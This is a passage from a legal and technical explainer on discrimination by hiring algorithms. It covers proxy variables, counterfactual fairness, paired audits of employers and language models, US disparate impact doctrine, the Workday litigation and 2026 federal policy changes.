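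Suppose that group A in the hiring example is men and group B is women, and that the application form asks about career breaks of more than a year. *Algorithmic discrimination*, a survey of US legal practice, lists gaps in employment history among the variables that can stand in for race or sex. Say 400 of the women and 50 of the men report a break. The employer trains the model on ratings by managers who preferred men, so the model learns to subtract points for being a woman. The developer then deletes the sex column and retrains the model. Since 89% of the people with a career break are women, the model can reproduce part of the managers' preference by subtracting points for the break instead.

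Consider a model that gives a career break a weight of −1, and an applicant whose other features add up to 0.5. Without a break, the applicant's score is 0.62. With one, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. At a threshold of 0.5, the break changes the decision from selection to rejection.

US law would treat this as disparate treatment only if the employer used career breaks to keep women out. UK law would probably treat it as indirect discrimination, because the 50 men with breaks lose points too. If the form recorded maternity leave instead, everyone who lost points would be a woman, and the employer could face a claim of direct discrimination even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

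An investigator who relies on an average measure can easily miss a proxy of this kind. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test models. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Its association with sex was only 0.271, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). But all but four of the 22,047 people recorded as "husband" or "wife" had the expected sex. The overall association was low because the other categories, such as "unmarried", were much less predictive of sex.

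The investigator needs a reason for the link as well as a correlation, even if the correlation is perfect. All 23 people in the same dataset who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small sample, and the Court of Justice has held that a country of birth does not establish ethnic origin. For "husband" and "wife", the reason is that the words themselves specify a person's sex.

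Features can also form a proxy together even when none of them is a proxy alone. Imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attending it is weak evidence of a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and being over 50 is weak evidence too. But if everyone over 50 who attended the school is a man, a model that combines the two facts can identify those people as men with certainty. The usual test for proxies, training a second model to predict the protected attribute, will find the combination only if the second model can combine features as flexibly as the first. An investigator who searches many combinations will also find some that match a group by chance, and so needs to check any promising one on new data.

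Weerts and colleagues call a feature's ability to reveal a protected attribute "proxy capacity" and its effect on the decision "proxy use". A photograph can reveal skin colour, but a model that checks whether the photograph is in focus may not use that information. An investigator can measure proxy use by changing the suspected proxy, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. This is simple for a single column but much harder for a writing style or a pattern of pixels, because nobody knows precisely what to change.

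Removing the attribute can even be a mistake. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK law does not generally ban knowing or considering a protected characteristic. If including the characteristic makes a model more accurate and nobody is treated less favourably as a result, the employer may avoid direct discrimination, though they found no UK legal guidance on this for automated decisions.

### Treating like people alike, formally

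Researchers have tried to express the principle behind disparate treatment mathematically. Under the individual fairness constraint of Dwork and colleagues, two applicants' chances of selection may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. Suppose only a test marked out of 100 matters, and the distance is the difference in marks divided by 100. Applicants with 64 and 66 marks are then at distance 0.02, so their chances of selection may differ by at most 2 percentage points. A pass mark of 65 breaks this rule because the applicant with 66 is certain to be selected and the other has no chance. To satisfy the constraint, the employer would have to use a lottery in which the chance of selection rises gradually with the mark.

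Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, took a different approach and compared each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same, with the same probability, had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, X is the person's observed features, Ŷ is the model's output, and U is a set of background factors that group membership does not affect. A←a′ means "with the attribute set to a′". The equation must hold for every possible output y and every other group a′.

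To check it, an analyst needs a causal diagram, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. For example, the diagram for a test that is biased against group B has arrows from skill and group to the test mark, and from the mark to the employer's decision. No arrow runs from group to skill, so skill belongs to U. In this example, the mark equals skill for applicants in group A but is 10 points lower than skill for those in group B.

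An applicant from group B with a skill of 70 gets a mark of 60. The analyst infers her skill from her mark and group, changes her group to A, and recalculates her mark, which becomes 70. If the pass mark is 65, an employer that ignores group membership rejects her but would have accepted her had she been in group A. The model is not counterfactually fair because it ignores group membership. Adding 10 points to every mark in group B would make it fair, because her adjusted mark would then be 70 in either group.

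A paired test, which changes only the signal of group membership, gives the opposite result. If two applicants, one from each group, both have a mark of 60, the model that ignores group treats them identically, while the one that adds 10 points rejects the applicant from A and accepts the applicant from B. Individual fairness gives the same result as the paired test if the distance between applicants is measured in marks, and the same result as counterfactual fairness if it is measured in skill. Adding points by group would also raise the question, discussed later, of whether a correction is itself disparate treatment.

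Judges use similar reasoning without equations. A case study of a food-delivery company's rider-ranking system, also titled *Counterfactual fairness*, notes that the court in that dispute applied a definition of direct discrimination that includes both actual and hypothetical comparisons. The company had already used a similar hypothetical comparison, running a simulation to keep work accidents and platform failures from lowering riders' rankings.

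### Can an investigator change race and nothing else?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking about Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that counterfactual thinking about discrimination rests on a misunderstanding of race. In a drug trial, researchers can give a pill to one of two similar patients and not the other. Race is a social position that involves where people live, how teachers and police officers treat them, and what others expect of them, so it can't be added or removed in this way. Changing only skin colour or a name does not produce the same person with a different race, but an analyst who changes everything that race involves may have little left to hold constant.

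She and the philosopher Lily Hu applied the objection to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A diagram with an arrow from sex to career breaks assumes that career breaks are a separate effect of sex. But if being a woman in a particular society partly means being expected to interrupt your career to raise children, the arrow is a mistake. Changing the person's sex in the diagram would then also change what other parts of the diagram mean.

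The problem also arises in statistics when an employer holds education constant in comparing Black and White applicants, because race may have affected their education. Stanford AI Lab describes this as post-treatment bias, since schooling comes after a person is assigned to a racial group at birth. The comparison can hide earlier disadvantage.

Defenders of counterfactual methods reply that an auditor who uses a causal model must state exactly what caused the unfavourable treatment, such as a name on a form or a long history of segregated schooling. Critics can then dispute a specific causal link. Courts also still use hypothetical comparisons, as *Bostock* shows, so an investigator who refuses to make them will have trouble presenting a case. But *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* calls tests that change a single attribute brittle and warns that the same narrow reasoning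 could work against civil rights in other cases.

The best reply to this objection works only for paired tests. An auditor who changes the name on a CV changes a signal of race, not race itself, and can keep everything else on the page fixed. If the employer or model responds differently, that is good evidence of different treatment. The objection still limits what the auditor can conclude if the response is the same, because a model that ignores names may rely heavily on postcodes or career breaks. The objection is much more damaging to counterfactual fairness, which requires a complete account of what would have been different in the person's life.

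### Paired tests of employers and language models

Economists have used paired tests on human employers for decades. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

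The design suits models even better, because an auditor can send the same model thousands of applications. An early experiment on Google's advertising used 1,000 simulated web users who differed only in the sex recorded in their settings. According to Stanford AI Lab, Google showed one advertisement for a career-change service 1,816 times to the users listed as male and 311 times to those listed as female.

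In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software to many large employers, must face claims that it unlawfully rejected job applicants, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs say the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. US employment law has usually held employers, rather than their suppliers, responsible, so the case matters whatever the court finds about the software.

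*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest paired test of language models so far, appeared in the same month. It gave 14 models real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US, with four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 advertisements, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should call the applicant. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so that random variation would not look like discrimination.

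Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers reveal a preference. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, there were 1,396 of them. The White applicant alone got a "yes" in 953, and the Black applicant alone in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12% of all the pairs, so White names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. If the model had no preference, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour one applicant as the other. McNemar's test, which measures how far the split departs from that, gives

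χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear preference. Gao and colleagues repeated the test for sex on 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each, and found a similar reversal. The table shows five of the models.

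| Model | Race gap, in percentage points (positive favours White names) | Sex gap, in percentage points (positive favours men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overshot and then improved. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) had no clear preference. But the claim that bias reversed between generations rests on a single model from 2023, and the study did not compare versions of one model before and after training to reduce bias. There is better evidence that most later models favour Black applicants and women. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction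 when they added realistic details to their tests.

An earlier study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), complicates the result for race. It had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. The two studies used different models and asked for different kinds of answer, so their results need not contradict each other. Averaging over men and women can also hide such a pattern. If Black women had a 2-point advantage over White women and Black men a 1-point disadvantage against White men, the two gaps would average to a half-point advantage for Black applicants. An auditor should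 therefore report each combination of race and sex separately.

A model's bias is not lawful merely because it favours a historically disadvantaged group. Title VII protects applicants of every race and both sexes, so a White man who loses an interview because of his name also has grounds to complain. In the US he would still have to connect the model's behaviour to someone's intent. An employer that kept the model after seeing the results of a paired test would find that intent harder to deny.

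### Separating qualifications from proxies

A paired test keeps qualifications equal, so it can't show how much of the gap between real groups of applicants comes from differences in qualifications and how much from proxies. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents a dataset built to separate the two. It contains 60,884 invented CVs for five occupations. The applicants have realistic combinations of age, race, sex, education, experience and home state, based on US surveys, and their names come from official records. The dataset therefore preserves differences between groups in experience and qualifications, which a paired test removes.

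They then split the effect of a protected attribute on a model's score into several parts. The direct effect does not pass through the measured qualifications or proxies. The rest passes either through education and experience, which they treat as legitimate, or through name and address, which they treat as proxies.

In an invented example, women score 60 on average and men 66, a total effect of 6 points. Men with the qualifications, names and addresses they would have had as women would score 61, so the direct effect is 1 point and the other 5 come through qualifications and proxies (names and addresses). Restoring only these men's own qualifications raises their score to 65, and restoring only their own names and addresses raises it to 63. The effect of qualifications is therefore 4 points if the analyst restores them first (65 − 61) and 3 points if last (66 − 63). Yu and colleagues average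 the two orders, which gives 3.5 points for qualifications and, by the same method, 1.5 for proxies.

The study applied the method to four models that read text and four that read images, across 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected attribute. In 53 combinations, qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect. In six, the effect ran through qualifications alone, and in another six through proxies alone. In six combinations, the direct effect and the other effects were in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, so an auditor comparing only the average scores of men and women would have seen no problem.

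The researchers found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the CV did not openly reveal the protected attribute, and they interpreted this as the models inferring the attribute. But a model that sees only a CV can respond to sex only through something in the CV, so the effect must come from details that the study's categories missed or from estimation errors. The categories are fairly broad because the researchers grouped variables with many possible values to make the estimates stable. The result is good evidence that deleting a label leaves information about sex in the CV, but weaker evidence about the path by which that information affects the model's output.

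Adding artificial portraits to the CVs noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. An employer can avoid that risk by not asking for a photograph.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between qualifications and proxies is a legal and moral choice that people cannot settle with the method. They describe effects that run through names and addresses as unlawful under Title VII. This is too simple for disparate treatment, because a US court would usually also want evidence that someone intended the effect. Their legitimate path is also open to challenge, because years of experience may reflect earlier discrimination, and an employer may demand more of them than the job needs.

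## Deciding whether a model has an unjustified unequal effect: disparate impact

If a US employer's model subtracts points for career breaks but the employer does not intend to exclude women, it will usually defeat a claim of disparate treatment. It may still lose a claim of disparate impact, which depends on whether it can justify the penalty's unequal effect, regardless of intent. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asks whether any given screening device measures what the job requires.

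### From Griggs to the three-step test

Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, kept Black workers at a plant in North Carolina in the lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, it began requiring newcomers to the better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees who had neither a diploma nor a test result continued to do those jobs satisfactorily.

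In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had not meant to discriminate, but ruled against it because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). It held that workers at Alaskan salmon canneries could not rely on a racial imbalance between kinds of job alone and had to identify the practice that caused it. They also had to disprove the employer's justification. Congress reversed that burden of proof in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts. A claim now has three steps.

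| Step | Who must prove it | Evidence about a model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The claimant | Selection rates by group at the stage where the model acts, with the version and threshold in use at the time |
| The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Proof that scores predict performance, using a measure other than the labels that trained the model |
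| An equally effective alternative has less disparate impact, and the employer refuses it | The claimant | The accuracy, cost and selection rates of other models on the same applicants |

### Measuring the disparity

Since 1978, US agencies have used the four-fifths rule to judge gaps in selection rates. The rule flags a group's selection rate when it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted jointly. In the hiring example, group B's 28% selection rate is 56% of group A's 50% rate, so the rule flags it. Group B would need 400 selections to reach the 80% threshold.

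A ratio takes no account of the number of applicants. Courts therefore also ask how easily chance could produce the gap if the employer were really selecting from both groups at the same rate. The usual statistic is

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

where p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here p is 780/2,000, or 0.39, the denominator is 0.0218, and z is 0.22/0.0218, or about 10.1. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The Supreme Court said in a 1977 case on grand juries that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation. A gap of ten leaves no room for it.

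The four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree when samples are small. Suppose a firm selects 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 6 of 20 from group B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.6, well below four-fifths, but the difference is not statistically significant (z is about 1.3). Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in three. Selecting two more applicants from group B would raise the ratio to 0.8.

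With very large numbers of applicants, the ratio and the significance test disagree the other way. If a model selects 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 48% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.96 and z is 2.8. A vendor that screens millions of people will find almost any gap statistically significant, so significance is little help in judging whether the gap matters. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people. An investigator should report the ratio, the z value and the number of applicants affected.

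The ratio also depends on whether the investigator compares selection rates or rejection rates. If an employer passes 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.98, but the second group's rejection rate is three times the first's.

Evaluators have to measure the unequal effect at the step where the model is used, because the law concerns a particular practice. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of White candidates, and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the test had still excluded the Black candidates who failed it. An employer therefore can't excuse a model that screens out a disproportionate share of group B by favouring the members of group B who get through.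 If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the 1991 Act lets a claimant challenge the whole process, which may help when several models feed into one another.

Causation is harder to establish because half of group A but only 30% of group B are qualified, so some gap would appear even if the model treated equally qualified people alike. If it selected from group B at group A's rates, which are 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, it would take 240 + 140 = 380 of the 1,000 people in group B, or 38%. Of the 22-point gap, 12 points therefore come from the different shares of qualified applicants, and 10 come from the model's lower selection rates for people in group B with the same qualifications. A model that treated the two groups identically in this sense would still fail the four-fifths rule, because 38% is only 0.76 of group A's rate. One of the main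 questions in the current dispute over the doctrine is how much of the 22-point gap the employer is responsible for.

### Justifying the model and proposing another

The employer can answer a proven disparity by showing that the model is job-related. The guidelines recognise three kinds of proof. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with important elements of work, content validity means that the test is a fair sample of the work, and construct validity means that the test measures a trait the job requires. A programming exercise might have content validity. A model that scores CVs usually has to rely on criterion validity, because a CV is not a sample of the work.

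In the hiring example, 610 of the 780 people selected (78%) are qualified, compared with 190 of the 1,220 rejected (16%). The employer would have a strong case if it could establish those figures, but it observes performance only among the people it hired. Nearly all of them had high scores, and a correlation measured over such a narrow range understates how well the score predicts performance in the whole pool. Statisticians can adjust for this, but only by making assumptions about people whose performance nobody observed.

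Validation can also be circular. If a developer trains a model on managers' ratings and then validates it against the same managers' ratings, the model will appear accurate even if it reproduces their prejudices.

A valid model can still be unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that serves its purpose with less disparity. Developers can often train several models of similar accuracy that differ in their effects on groups, so the claimant needs access to the data and to the expertise to build and compare them. Suppose an alternative model decided 1,640 of the 2,000 cases correctly, as the present one does, cost no more, and selected 33% of group B instead of 28%. The employer would have little reason to refuse it. If the alternative got 1,630 right, half a percentage point fewer, the outcome would depend on how strictly a court interpreted "equally effective".

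### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, an employer who applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone commits indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives use similar language and require the means to be "appropriate and necessary". The criterion could be a model, a threshold or a single feature.

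Neither system has a four-fifths rule. The *Seymour-Smith* litigation concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, a ratio of 0.89. In 2000, a majority of the House of Lords held that the disparity was large enough to need justification, partly because it had persisted for years, though they found the rule justified.

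Claimants in the UK don't have to explain why a test disadvantages their group. The Home Office required civil servants to pass a skills assessment before promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for White candidates, and nobody knew why. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the claimants only needed to show the link between the assessment and the disadvantage. The same approach would help someone challenge a model whose workings even its developer can't explain.

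The larger difference is in the justification. Under US law, the employer must show that a practice is job related, and the claimant must then find a less harmful alternative. In the UK and the EU, the employer must show that its means are proportionate, so an available, less harmful method weakens the employer's case. UK courts also weigh the importance of the aim against the seriousness of the disadvantage. A slightly more accurate model that excluded many more people from group B could fail that test even if no equally accurate model existed. The US test has no separate stage for this weighing.

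### Does the doctrine suit algorithms?

Scholars have doubted for a decade that a test designed for diplomas and written examinations works for machine learning. Barocas and Selbst thought that most models would survive the business necessity defence, since developers build them to find the correlations with job performance that the defence requires. Pauline Kim, a specialist in employment law, called the doctrine "a poor fit" in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). If a developer selected features because they correlate with performance, testing whether the model is related to the job only checks whether the developer found a correlation. She wanted employers to also show that the data were sound and the relationship meaningful.

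Yunsieg Kim and Eisler take the opposite view. They argue that algorithms suit the doctrine better than the human decisions it was made for because, as they point out, a model's outputs are replicable. An algorithm also applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager's judgement changes with mood, fatigue and the order of the CVs. They call an algorithm "flat" because it is one process with defined inputs and outputs, not a mixture of culture, habit and motive.

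These properties matter most at the first step. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion and the women had not identified a common way of exercising that discretion. A model used for every applicant is a common practice almost by definition. Replicability also helps claimants test alternatives, because they can remove a feature, retrain the model and measure the difference, which they can't do with a manager's judgment.

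Kim and Eisler are less persuasive on business necessity, where they expect an employer that can't explain its model to struggle to defend it. An employer can show criterion validity without explaining how the scores arise, because the requirement is that scores correlate with performance, and an opaque model's scores can correlate highly. Pauline Kim's objection therefore still applies at this step.

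Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the barriers civil rights lawyers attacked in the 1960s and 1970s tended to make hiring both less fair and less accurate, so removing them improved both. Duke Power's diploma rule, for example, excluded capable workers. A model trained on abundant data may instead detect real consequences of inequality, so its disparities can grow as its accuracy improves. Disparate impact doctrine offers little guidance on how to weigh accuracy against disparity, or on what to do when a correction narrows one kind of disparity and widens another. Models may also disadvantage groups that no statute protects, such as people who share a combination of browser, address and shopping habits.

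Few lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination have succeeded, even though algorithms are said to be easy to test. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that a model assessed them, and those who do see only their own result. They propose letting testers sue after sending in invented applications, making organisations report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit aggregate results. Testing is better suited to disparate treatment, because a paired test holds constant the differences in experience, addresses and career breaks through which a neutral model affects groups unequally. Reporting and audits would capture the effect of those differences among real applicants.

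### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers that had rejected him, in a case that will test these arguments. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. Every employer turned him down, often outside business hours and once less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 the federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact. It accepted that a supplier could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 it gave preliminary permission for a nationwide collective action by applicants aged 40 and over. Although Workday's customers set up the software differently, the judge treated its recommendation system as a "unified policy" that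 applied to all of them. The women in *Wal-Mart* could not show such a common practice. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

The latest ruling, against Workday in June 2026, does not decide whether the software has a disparate impact, and neither do the earlier ones. The parties have argued about who may sue and who may be sued, and no jury has yet considered the figures that the three steps depend on.

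The collective action concerns age, for which the rules differ. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the federal age discrimination statute allows claims based on disparate impact, but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not consider alternatives. Two federal appeals courts have held that the statute's disparate impact provision protects employees but not job applicants. Those decisions don't bind the California court, but the case could fail on appeal for the same reason, regardless of the data.

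### The federal retreat

Private lawsuits such as Mobley's have become more important because the federal government has stopped bringing its own. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs agencies to end the use of disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Banks and colleagues, it also directs them to reconsider pending cases and settlements and to explore whether federal law can override state protections. As of December 2026, the order remains the basis of federal policy.

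The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the effects test from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively made companies consider race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

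The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026, and opponents have sued to overturn the change. The Justice Department had already concluded in a June 12 opinion that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows them.

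The EEOC is also dropping the four-fifths rule. On December 8, 2026, it rescinded its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on hiring and promotion, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). In its regulatory agenda, the agency had projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027 and would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines, National Law Review reported in July. The Office of Personnel Management has separately removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Employers and courts can still calculate the ratio, but they lose the EEOC's official view of when a gap is large enough to matter and what proof of validity it will accept.

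At the same meeting the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the annual report on race and sex that employers with 100 or more workers had filed for 60 years. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argued that the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity is discrimination and so push companies towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that erasing the data would only make discrimination harder to prove. She cited a waste company whose reports had shown one woman among about 50 workers over four years. Kim and Eisler had proposed these reports as the template for reporting on algorithms. The reports never covered rejected applicants, so they could not have shown a model's selection rates. But ending them makes a more detailed federal requirement unlikely for now.

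### The constitutional argument and the replies to it

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, set out the legal reasoning behind much of this in an opinion of June 9, 2026. The EEOC had asked whether its approach to Title VII was constitutional, and the office concluded that it was not.

Its argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race or to make others do so. The office claims that disparate impact liability makes others discriminate. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, had argued that almost any job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. If so, an employer can be sued over nearly everything it does, and validating each practice is expensive. The 1978 guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for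 a criterion validity study alone. It is cheaper to adjust decisions until the numbers balance, which discriminates against whoever loses by it. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out a promotion exam after White firefighters did best.

The office doesn't conclude that the 1991 Act is void. It says the Act is constitutional if courts treat unequal effects as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, not as a wrong in themselves. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act's ban on discriminatory results as requiring circumstances that strongly suggest intent. Three corrections to the Title VII test follow:

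- **Business necessity.** An employer need show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, diploma requirements and background checks are presumptively related to the job.
- **Causation.** The claimant must show, from the start of the case, that the practice itself caused the disparity and that outside factors did not.
- **Alternatives.** The claimant must prove that another practice would have less impact and work just as well, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

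These corrections would help the employer in the hiring example at every step. It could deny responsibility for the 12 points of the gap that come from different shares of qualified applicants. It could defend the model as plausibly related to the job without a validation study, and reject the rival model that gets ten more cases wrong. The career-break penalty would probably be allowed too, since an employer can plausibly connect recent experience with performance. Courts have usually read *Griggs* to require evidence of that connection from the employer.

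Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the opinion's account of the law in an essay described in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They accuse the office of inventing a conflict with equal protection and misdescribing the test, since Title VII doesn't require an employer's workforce to match any group's share of the population. An employer with a valid model and no better alternative may keep it even at a ratio of 0.56. They also say the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying the standard. They argue that Congress had the power to enact the 1991 provisions under both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment, and that courts should apply them as written.

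The wording of the Act supports them on some points. Congress put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that the employer has already met it. The statute doesn't contain the phrase "equally effective", which the office adds in brackets when quoting the third step. Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The office can reply that four justices had already used the "equally effective" standard in 1988. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) similarly objects that the corrections ignore what Congress intended in 1991 and would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

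Neither side has shown enough about how disparate impact liability affects employers' incentives. The office is right that an employer can feel pressure from a lawsuit it would eventually win. But *Ricci* concerns one city's decision, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city, so existing law already punishes the conduct that worries the office. The office's case would be stronger with evidence of how often employers respond to disparate impact by balancing numbers across groups and how often they drop a bad test.

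Banks and colleagues also think that equal protection should not prevent institutions from finding and correcting racial inequality, but they are much less confident that the Supreme Court agrees. *Callais* concerned electoral districts and did not change Title VII. But Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 specifically so that claimants would not have to prove intent, and the Court still moved the test most of the way back to requiring it. Congress's instruction in the employment provisions is less explicit. Five weeks after *Callais*, an unsigned order referred to "our colorblind Constitution", which Banks and colleagues say was the first time a majority had used the phrase with approval. They think the Court could either strike down disparate impact provisions or reinterpret them to require intent, as the office has done.

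These replies are compatible. Kim and Johnson explain why the present law should stand, while Banks and colleagues warn that it may not.

### What still binds an employer

The opinion guides the executive branch, and a later administration can withdraw it. It can't overrule *Griggs* or repeal the 1991 Act, and it expressly does not address age discrimination. The office also accepts that statistics can support a claim of intentional discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that applicants can still sue them under Title VII, and that future defendants will use the office's arguments. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). A company that stopped testing its model because the EEOC was no longer interested in disparate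 impact would have no evidence ready if a private claimant requested it.

State and local laws add further duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and make the quality of any bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, and employers must publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The employer in the hiring example would have to publish 0.56 for group B if the groups were defined by race or sex. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.56 would not by itself be a violation, but publishing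 it would give rejected applicants evidence they usually lack.

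## Choosing what to equalise between groups

The ratio that New York City requires employers to publish compares only selection rates. An employer could also check whether its model identifies capable applicants equally often in both groups, or whether the people it selects from each group perform equally well. A developer has to choose which of these quantities to equalise before correcting the model, because no realistic model can equalise all of them when base rates differ. These quantities are group averages, so the choice is separate from the individual and counterfactual criteria described earlier.

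### The group criteria

In the formulas below, the protected attribute A has the value a for group A and b for group B. Y is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, R is the score, and D is 1 if the employer selects the applicant.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

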